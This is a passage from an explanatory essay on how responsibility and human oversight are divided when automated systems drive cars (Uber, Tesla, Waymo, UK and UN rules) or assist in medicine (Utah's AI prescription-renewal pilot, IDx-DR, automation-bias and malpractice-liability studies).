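The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, placed more emphasis on the company's role. He called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, as Insurance Journal (2019)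 reported.

Prosecutors charged only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. In 2019, a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The outcome resembles a moral crumple zone, although Vasquez had more control than that term implies. She could probably have prevented the death by doing her job. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly over long periods, removed the colleague who might have told her to look up, and seldom checked whether she was watching the road. One person's lapse is much easier to prosecute than a series of management decisions, none of which would have killed anyone on its own.

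### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil court can divide the fault, as a federal jury in Miami did in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the car was travelling at 65 mph and Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car. But McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

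The jury found Tesla 33% at fault, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese article that relays the American site Electrek. The rest of the fault fell on McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately. The jury set the compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's part of the award was:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million in punitive damages ≈ $243 million

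So more than four fifths of what Tesla owes is punishment.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have been designed to prevent drivers from using Autopilot on roads like that one (*geofencing*), watch the driver with a camera, and brake for hazards outside the lane. They also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time. It argues that these features were neither customary nor widely available in 2019, and that braking for objects beside the road would have made cars stop for threats that did not exist. It adds that no buyer would expect a car to take back control from a driver who was steering and accelerating.

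This reply is stronger for the braking than for the other two features. General Motors had offered Super Cruise since 2017, with a camera that monitored the driver's face and a map that confined the system to certain highways. The system in Uber's test car also worked only on mapped routes. One manufacturer's practice does not make an industry custom, but one of Florida's two tests for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and it is very foreseeable that a Level 2 driver will look away.

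Causation is harder to settle. If Autopilot had refused to work on that road, McGee would have known that the car was not steering itself, and might not have reached for the phone. But people reach for phones in ordinary cars too. The plaintiffs maintain that he had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If he was, some of his recklessness came from what Tesla had told him.

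Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $128 million. Curley's later *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* reported that Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict in November 2026. The appeal had not been decided by then.

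### Ten seconds to take over

Both crashes happened while a driver was supposed to be watching. Level 3 automation removes that requirement, so it depends on how quickly people can return to driving. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph. Drivers who had nothing else to do took a median of about 4.6 seconds to resume control after a request, and those who had been reading took about 6.1 seconds. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The participants faced no hazard and could take their time, whereas people generally respond faster in emergencies.

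Drivers can also take hold of the wheel before they are driving well again. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in another simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably again.

UN Regulation 157, an international standard for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, normally allows the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. The system must keep driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, it starts a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, which brings the car to a stop. The manoeuvre may start sooner if the car or the system has a severe fault.

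Ten seconds would have been enough for the typical driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment to take over, but not for the slowest, and Merat and colleagues' drivers needed far longer to steer steadily. Under the regulation, the car stops automatically if the driver is too slow to take over. This is better than continuing with nobody in control, though a stationary car on a motorway is also a hazard.

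A longer warning would require the system to detect hazards further ahead. The regulation at first limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a car at that speed covers 167 metres in ten seconds. Since 2023 it has permitted 130 km/h, or 361 metres in ten seconds. The long-range radar on Uber's test car reached 180 metres, about five seconds' travel at that higher speed. Ten seconds' notice is therefore realistic for things the system can detect well in advance, such as the end of the motorway. If a tyre falls off the lorry in front, the system has to respond without the driver's help, whatever the driver's formal duties are.

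### How the British Act moves responsibility

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised vehicle to have a company responsible for the way it drives, as the law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light.

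The immunity covers only the driving. A user-in-charge who is drunk or has no licence still commits an offence, because the Act excludes the driver's condition and qualifications from the immunity. The user-in-charge also remains responsible for unpaid tolls, for leaving the car parked illegally, and for tampering with it so that the system works where it isn't authorised to.

When the car issues a takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand", the immunity continues until the transition period ends. After that, the user-in-charge can be prosecuted like any other driver, unless the offence results from the car's breach of certain requirements of its authorisation. The Act also covers bad handovers. If, for example, the car drifts towards the next lane and the user takes over just before it crosses the line, she keeps the immunity for what follows from the car's error, provided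 she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could in that situation.

But to use the immunity in a criminal case, the user must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and, normally, that no transition period had run out. Most of the evidence will be in the car's records. If the company holds them, she may depend on data from the organisation that would have to answer for the driving if she did not. The immunity will protect drivers much less if they cannot get those records quickly and in a form that a court can use.

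The immunity is in Part 2 of the Act and is not yet in effect. Most of Part 5, which sets up permits for automated passenger services, came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Wikipedia's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* reports that the government has delayed full operation of the Act from 2026 to late 2027. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is already in force. It makes the insurer compensate the victims when a listed automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault.

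The Act requires journeys with nobody in charge on board to have a licensed operator that detects and responds to problems, as the law firm CMS notes in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. California has taken a simpler step towards the same end. Rules approved in April 2026 let police cite the company for a driverless car's traffic violations, according to Zhou (2026) in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

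### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Most of the evidence on Level 4 comes from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive without anyone at the wheel. Its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

The IIHS researchers started from federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. They could not compare these directly with reports of human drivers' crashes, because companies operating driverless cars had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off, then kept the 22% of the remaining 736 crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below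 that of human drivers in the same cities.

Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury, and adjusts human drivers' crash rate for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

| | IIHS: crashes people would report to police | Waymo: crashes with a reported injury |
|---|---|---|
| All cities | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |
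| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The two sets of figures differ most for San Francisco and Austin. The IIHS sample for Austin was small, and the San Francisco gap may partly reflect the different types of crash and Waymo's adjustment for location. Across all cities, IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's. That agreement makes the overall result fairly credible, although both studies depend on Waymo's mileage figures.

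Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the human benchmark, a reduction of 95%. This implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to compare deaths alone. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance, and fewer would be expected on slow city streets.

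The human benchmark also includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for deciding whether more Waymos would make a city's streets safer. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, experienced taxi driver would want a stricter benchmark, which neither study provides.

### What the crash rate does not count

Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers exclude freeways, where its worst recent problems have occurred. On 5 November 2026, three of its taxis drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after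 construction zone incidents*. Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states.

Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled about 3,800 cars in June to change their software, and resumed the rides in July. It filed two more recalls in November, one over closed freeway lanes, for which it had not yet found a remedy, and the other over police officers who direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

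Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing. Federal regulators are now investigating whether the software fix worked, since most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations for such violations since March 2026.

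Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the closed freeway lanes, so those incidents do not add to its crash rate. They still put road workers at risk, however low the average crash rate is. They also show a weakness that human drivers do not share. Every Waymo runs similar software, so many cars can misread a row of cones in the same way, as three did at the same site. But a successful correction reaches the whole fleet at once, which driver training cannot do.

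The regulator's response seems proportionate. It let Waymo keep operating on surface streets, where its safety record is good, but barred it from freeways until the company can demonstrate a remedy. A ban on all driving would have been hard to defend given the injury figures, as would allowing more freeway driving after a first correction had failed.

Remote staff are a limited safeguard against such errors. When a Waymo car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it can request help from an employee, who sees the car's camera views and might suggest a lane or a path around an obstacle. The employee does not steer, and the car remains responsible for driving safely. This differs from live supervision because the software controls when help is requested. If it does not detect that a lane is closed, it will not request help with the closure.

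Many cars may also need help at the same moment. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, some Waymo cars blocked the streets while they waited for replies to their requests for confirmation. The company said afterwards that its cars had sent so many requests that the replies came late.

A driverless car can cause harm even when it is trying to stop safely. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most collisions, but the software had not detected that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

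### Cars and autopilots compared

Tesla calls its Level 2 system Autopilot, but the Tempe and Florida crashes show how driving automation differs from an aircraft's autopilot. An aircraft's autopilot is easy to check because its function is narrow, while a car has to interpret everything on the road, including, in Tempe, a woman with a bicycle. A car at 65 mph also covers 95 feet every second, so Vasquez and McGee had far less time to recover than even the crew of Air France 447.

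Training helps less than one might expect. Vasquez was a paid operator on a familiar route, and the NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. Uber's software alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help. A Level 2 system is therefore poorly suited to the light supervision that an autopilot gets in cruise, and a camera that checks whether the driver is watching seems a minimum requirement.

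Level 3 restores the alarm but no longer requires the driver to watch the road. Her position is closer to that of the resting pilot in the proposals for single-pilot cruise than to that of a pilot at the controls. The experiments gave the resting pilot 15 minutes to recover, while the driver gets ten seconds. This is defensible because the car can stop automatically, which an airliner in cruise cannot do.

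Level 4 cars can drive with nobody in the driver's seat, so the comparison with pilots no longer applies. Whether Level 4 is justified depends on whether it causes less harm than the drivers it replaces, and whether someone other than Waymo can check. Aviation is well ahead on independent checking. IIHS found the current reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars and recommended improving it. An obvious first step would be to require every company to report its driverless miles, which Waymo now does voluntarily.

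## Medicine: AI prescription renewals and doctors who rely on AI advice

A car crash is usually obvious, but a patient on the wrong medicine may only seem to be getting sicker. This makes it harder to judge when a medical AI system can safely work without a doctor. Utah is testing this with software that renews prescriptions, and plans to reduce doctors' review in stages. In most of medicine, AI systems only advise, and the doctor has to decide when to defer to them. A patient may sue her if she gets it wrong.

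### What the Utah system may renew

The company Doctronic runs an AI health assistant and a video-consultation service. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for a limited period so that a company can test an AI product. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Doctronic's system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug and it is on a list of 192 drugs. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

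Most drugs on the list are common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, considers most of them low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. The state later removed butalbital (a sedative in some headache pills) and flecainide (a heart-rhythm drug).

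A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software compares the photograph with records in Surescripts, a national prescription network, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent lab tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal. It must pass the case to a doctor if the case is complex, the information conflicts, or the drug may be harming the patient. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any time.

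Much of this depends on what the patient remembers and chooses to tell. The system was not required to consult her regular doctor's records, which might show a worrying kidney test she has forgotten. The state considered such a requirement in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists better use of health records among the pilot's improvements.

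### Which phase the pilot has reached

The signed agreement removes doctors' review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Kind of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Prior approval |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Later review |
| 3 | All others | 5–10% of renewals each month | Later review of a sample |

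The state has since made it harder to leave phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot would originally have advanced after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the state's approval. The change is sensible because 250 correct renewals of blood-pressure pills reveal little about how the system handles antidepressants. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can leave phase one.

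News reports often described the system as if it had already finished phase one. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, described it as working "without physician involvement", but also mentioned that doctors were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class. As late as July 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) said that Utah was letting an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor.

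A doctor was approving every renewal, as the state told the medical board in April, and the pilot was still in phase one seven months after its January launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The early reports described what the agreement might eventually allow as if it were already happening. The pilot therefore offers no evidence yet about how the system performs unsupervised. Its first term ran until October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision by the state.

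### Five months of results

Utah published the first five months of results in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who judged 31% of these escalations overcautious.

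Multiplying these percentages gives the following split for every 100 requests, assuming that a doctor who called an escalation overcautious would have renewed the prescription.

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor wanted more than a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| System passed the case to a doctor | 8.7 | 19.3 |

The system and the doctor agreed in about 85 cases out of 100, but a program that approved every request would have agreed in about 74. A better test is how many doubtful cases the system caught. Doctors wanted more than a simple renewal in about 26 cases, and the system had flagged 19 of them, or 75%.

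A second doctor reviewed the recommendations that the first had questioned, and usually agreed with them. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. By that count, the system caught about 90% of the doubtful cases. But the second doctor did not review the recommendations that the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the system's score.

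The state's slides also report that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that the system's judgment is not unusual. But if doctors often disagree about renewals, matching their rate of agreement is not a demanding standard.

### What agreement can show about safety

Agreement is good evidence that the system isn't making frequent, obvious mistakes, but much weaker evidence about mistakes that the doctors and the system share. The doctors judged each renewal from information the system had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new medicine, both could agree on a dangerous renewal. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and were checking an existing recommendation, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate.

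An agreement rate also counts trivial and fatal differences equally. The state did look at severity. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that, at about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between doctor and system as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. This is reassuring, but the state learns of an incident only if somebody connects the harm with the renewal. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

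The threshold of 250 renewals is also small. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to the F-16 tests, 250 renewals without a harmful mistake would be compatible with a harmful mistake rate of about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250). At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 harmful ones. A threshold of 250 can expose a system that is often wrong, but it will probably miss one that makes rare but serious mistakes.

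The later phases would find some of these rarer mistakes, but often too late for the patient concerned. In phase two, a doctor who reviews a 90-day renewal within a week can still stop most of the doses. In phase three, at least nine in ten renewals would go out without a doctor reviewing them before or after. Reviewing a sample is useful for estimating an error rate, but it protects few individual patients. Suppose the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a certain dangerous mistake in one out of 1,000, or about ten times a month. A 5% sample would have a 39% chance of including at least one of those cases, and a 10% sample a 63% chance, and the reviewer would still have to notice the mistake.

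To learn whether the system is safe, the state would have to compare patients who used it with similar patients who renewed in the usual way, and count hospital admissions, missed doses and dangerous drug combinations in both groups. The results might favour the system even if it makes mistakes. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine. But the state had no robust evidence of benefits at three months, and planned to measure most of them in later phases.

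Doctronic had also supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of cases but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The five months of renewals are better evidence, even though their agreement rate is below 99.2%, because the company's two founders were among the study's authors and diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether to continue a drug.

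### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every renewal needs clinical judgment, because a doctor may have to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without that judgment, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

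The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials replied that the pilot was already safe and met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every decision. They invited the board to examine the data, reminded it that its role was advisory, and objected in a footnote that such letters should come out of public meetings.

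The officials' reply defended phase one well, but the board was mainly worried about what would happen when doctors stopped approving renewals. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, raised the same concern in May, warning that staged designs turn continuous human review into occasional review. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in June to press for safeguards that preserve doctors' oversight.

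One weakness in the board's argument is that it compared the software with a careful doctor who reassesses the patient at each renewal. If many doctors renew prescriptions after only a glance at the chart, the software might be more thorough than they are. The board had the stronger case on consultation. Doctronic's proposal described the pilot as an opportunity for the board to learn and promised to share the results with it, yet nobody told the board about the pilot before it launched.

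The state has since set up a working group with the board. In October 2026, the state approved three more medical pilots and announced outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One of them, from the company Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because its software starts new prescriptions, although only for acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand and for the next 400 within about a week. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Nolla met the board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

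For pilots like Nolla's, the state also set a passing mark: doctors must agree with the system at least 95% of the time, and the system must never miss a condition that requires it to stop. Doctronic's signed agreement lists rates that the company must measure but not the levels it must reach. Under a 95% rule, Doctronic's system would fail if only the first doctor's verdicts counted (91%) but pass if either doctor's approval were enough (97%). A passing mark therefore means little unless the state also decides in advance how to count agreement.

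### Who is liable in Utah

Ordinarily, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Every renewal in the pilot carries a licensed physician's name, and this will remain true in the later phases, when the physician may never have seen the case. Under the agreement, however, Utah's licensing division promised not to discipline a Doctronic doctor whose only reliance on the system is being the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient or another clinician.

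The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* assures patients that named professionals are responsible for what the tool does, and that their licensing standards are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the agreement, which suspends enforcement of some of those standards.

The promise does not stop a patient from suing, because the agreement leaves all her legal remedies in place. The agreement also makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. It is unclear how a court would rule on such a claim. Mello told the Stanford page's interviewer that courts had not decided whether the company has a doctor's responsibility, mostly because nobody had asked them to. Her commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026), describes the safeguards for the first 250 patients. TechTarget reports that she found the contract unclear about the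 company's accountability for injuries.

In phase three, the named doctor would come close to being a moral crumple zone. If 1,000 renewals went out under her name, doctors would have reviewed only 50 to 100 of them. Insurance reduces the risk that she will have to pay for mistakes in the rest. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that holds its system to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The state now says that companies in its pilots must have insurance or enough money of their own to cover claims, and it bars them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. The agreement Doctronic signed in 2025 has no insurance clause. A clear rule that the company pays first for its system's mistakes would be better for both the patient and the doctor.

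Federal law adds another uncertainty. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### The precedent in eye disease

The FDA had already authorised a system that makes a diagnosis without a doctor. IDx-DR, which it approved for marketing in April 2018, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. An assistant in an ordinary doctor's office photographs the patient's eyes, and nobody has to interpret the images. The software reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that she should be tested again in 12 months.

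*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten sites. The researchers compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images. Among the 819 people they could fully analyse, the software detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease (87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90%). Both rates exceeded the minimum standards of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set before they began.

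The software missed about one case in eight, so an eye specialist with good equipment might well do better. But about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, the FDA noted, so their alternative to the software was often no examination.

The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for its system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. Since 2019, the American Medical Association has held that developers of autonomous medical AI should do so. A company can more easily accept this liability when its product answers one question and a trial has measured how often the answer is wrong.

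IDx-DR also had to pass a harder test than agreeing with a doctor who sees the same information. The reading centre had better images than the software, so it could detect disease that the software's photographs did not show clearly. An equivalent test for Doctronic would give the reviewing doctors the patient's full medical record and let them question her, without showing them the system's recommendation.

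### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Most medical AI leaves the decision to a doctor, which helps only if the doctor can tell when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

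| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Most experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study's design partly explains the size of the drop. Three in ten suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists had just seen ten correct ones in a row. The study also compared cases with right and wrong suggestions, not the same images with and without help, so some of the images might have been difficult anyway.

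A later experiment solved this last problem by having people judge the same material twice. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

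The 7% figure is a better measure of automation bias than the mammography figures because it counts only judgments that people had got right without help. It may still understate the problem in clinics, where doctors often see the AI's output first and have no estimate of their own to stick to.

Training doctors to use AI does not seem to stop them from following its mistakes. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All of them worked through six cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those whose advice was free of errors. The study was small and used text rather than images.

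Experiments with planted errors test what happens when the AI is wrong, but they don't measure whether patients are better off with it. The best evidence on that is the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, and most mammograms were read by one radiologist instead of the usual two. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group, against 1.76 in the other group, which met the trial's test for AI screening being no worse. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

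So doctors can do better with AI than without it despite automation bias, as Skitka's students did with their automated aid. MASAI is also a better model than Utah for deciding when to remove a human check. The Swedish researchers removed one of two readers for most women, then counted the cancers that each kind of screening had missed. They could not have found those cancers by measuring how often the readers agreed.

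A doctor who works with AI may also, over time, become worse at catching its mistakes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. But the result is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument about operators.

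### What mock jurors think of the doctor

A doctor choosing between her own judgment and the AI's will also think about being sued. American malpractice law asks whether she met the *standard of care*, roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same situation. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked through the possible combinations of advice, decision and outcome. They concluded that the law at the time protected doctors who kept to standard care, even if the AI had correctly recommended something else. The safest way for doctors to use AI is therefore only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which loses much of its benefit. They also expected that the standard might eventually require doctors to follow good AI advice.

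Jurors may not reason like lawyers. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who chose a drug dose after receiving AI advice and whose patient then came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted the advice. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect her in the same way. Participants seemed to regard following the AI's advice as fairly reasonable.

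For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had not used AI, some that the AI had also missed the abnormality, and some that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

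| Missed diagnosis | No AI | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

Overruling a correct AI raised the share of participants who blamed the radiologist by 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer, compared with using no AI. When the radiologist followed a wrong AI, the share was only slightly lower than with no AI, as the second column shows. These decreases were not statistically significant, and half or more of the participants still blamed the radiologist.

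A doctor can therefore lose either way, but she loses more often when she disagrees with the AI. If she thinks an alert is false, the safest choice for her may be to order another scan anyway. If only one alert in 20 is correct, following them all means 19 needless scans for each real finding, which hospitals employ radiologists to prevent. Nobody in these stories sued over a needless scan or biopsy, so the experiment doesn't measure that risk. Still, it suggests that the threat of a lawsuit could come close to forcing doctors to follow AI advice, even without a rule requiring it.

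The participants read short stories online, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation. Real malpractice cases also often settle before trial. The percentages therefore predict verdicts poorly, but the difference between the columns is probably more reliable, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and found the same pattern for both diseases.

Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025), in *Calibrating AI Reliance*, called these doctors' position a "superhuman dilemma". Hospitals and the public expect them to trust the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but they often haven't been given the information to tell the difference.

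### Ways to protect doctors and patients

One proposal, which Bernstein and colleagues also tested, is to tell jurors how often the AI errs. In the brain-bleed case, about half of the participants who were told that the system often raised false alarms sided with the patient against a radiologist who had overruled it, compared with nearly three quarters of those who weren't told. The effect was smaller in the cancer case. Courts should hear error rates because they are relevant to whether the doctor acted reasonably. But the maker's figures may come from other hospitals and scanners, and an average doesn't show whether the alert on a particular patient's scan looked convincing.

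Doctors could also record their own reading before they see the AI's. This counters automation bias and gives them evidence that they did their job. In another experiment by Bernstein's group, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, about three quarters of mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result available, compared with about half when he had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. However, hospitals often buy these systems to save radiologists time, which a second look at every scan could use up. A written record of each disagreement would also help a patient's lawyer whenever the AI turned out to be right.

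A legal safe harbour would protect doctors who follow an approved system. They would no longer fear being blamed for its mistakes, but they would also have a stronger reason to defer to it, even when they could see that its advice was wrong. Injured patients would receive no compensation unless somebody else paid.

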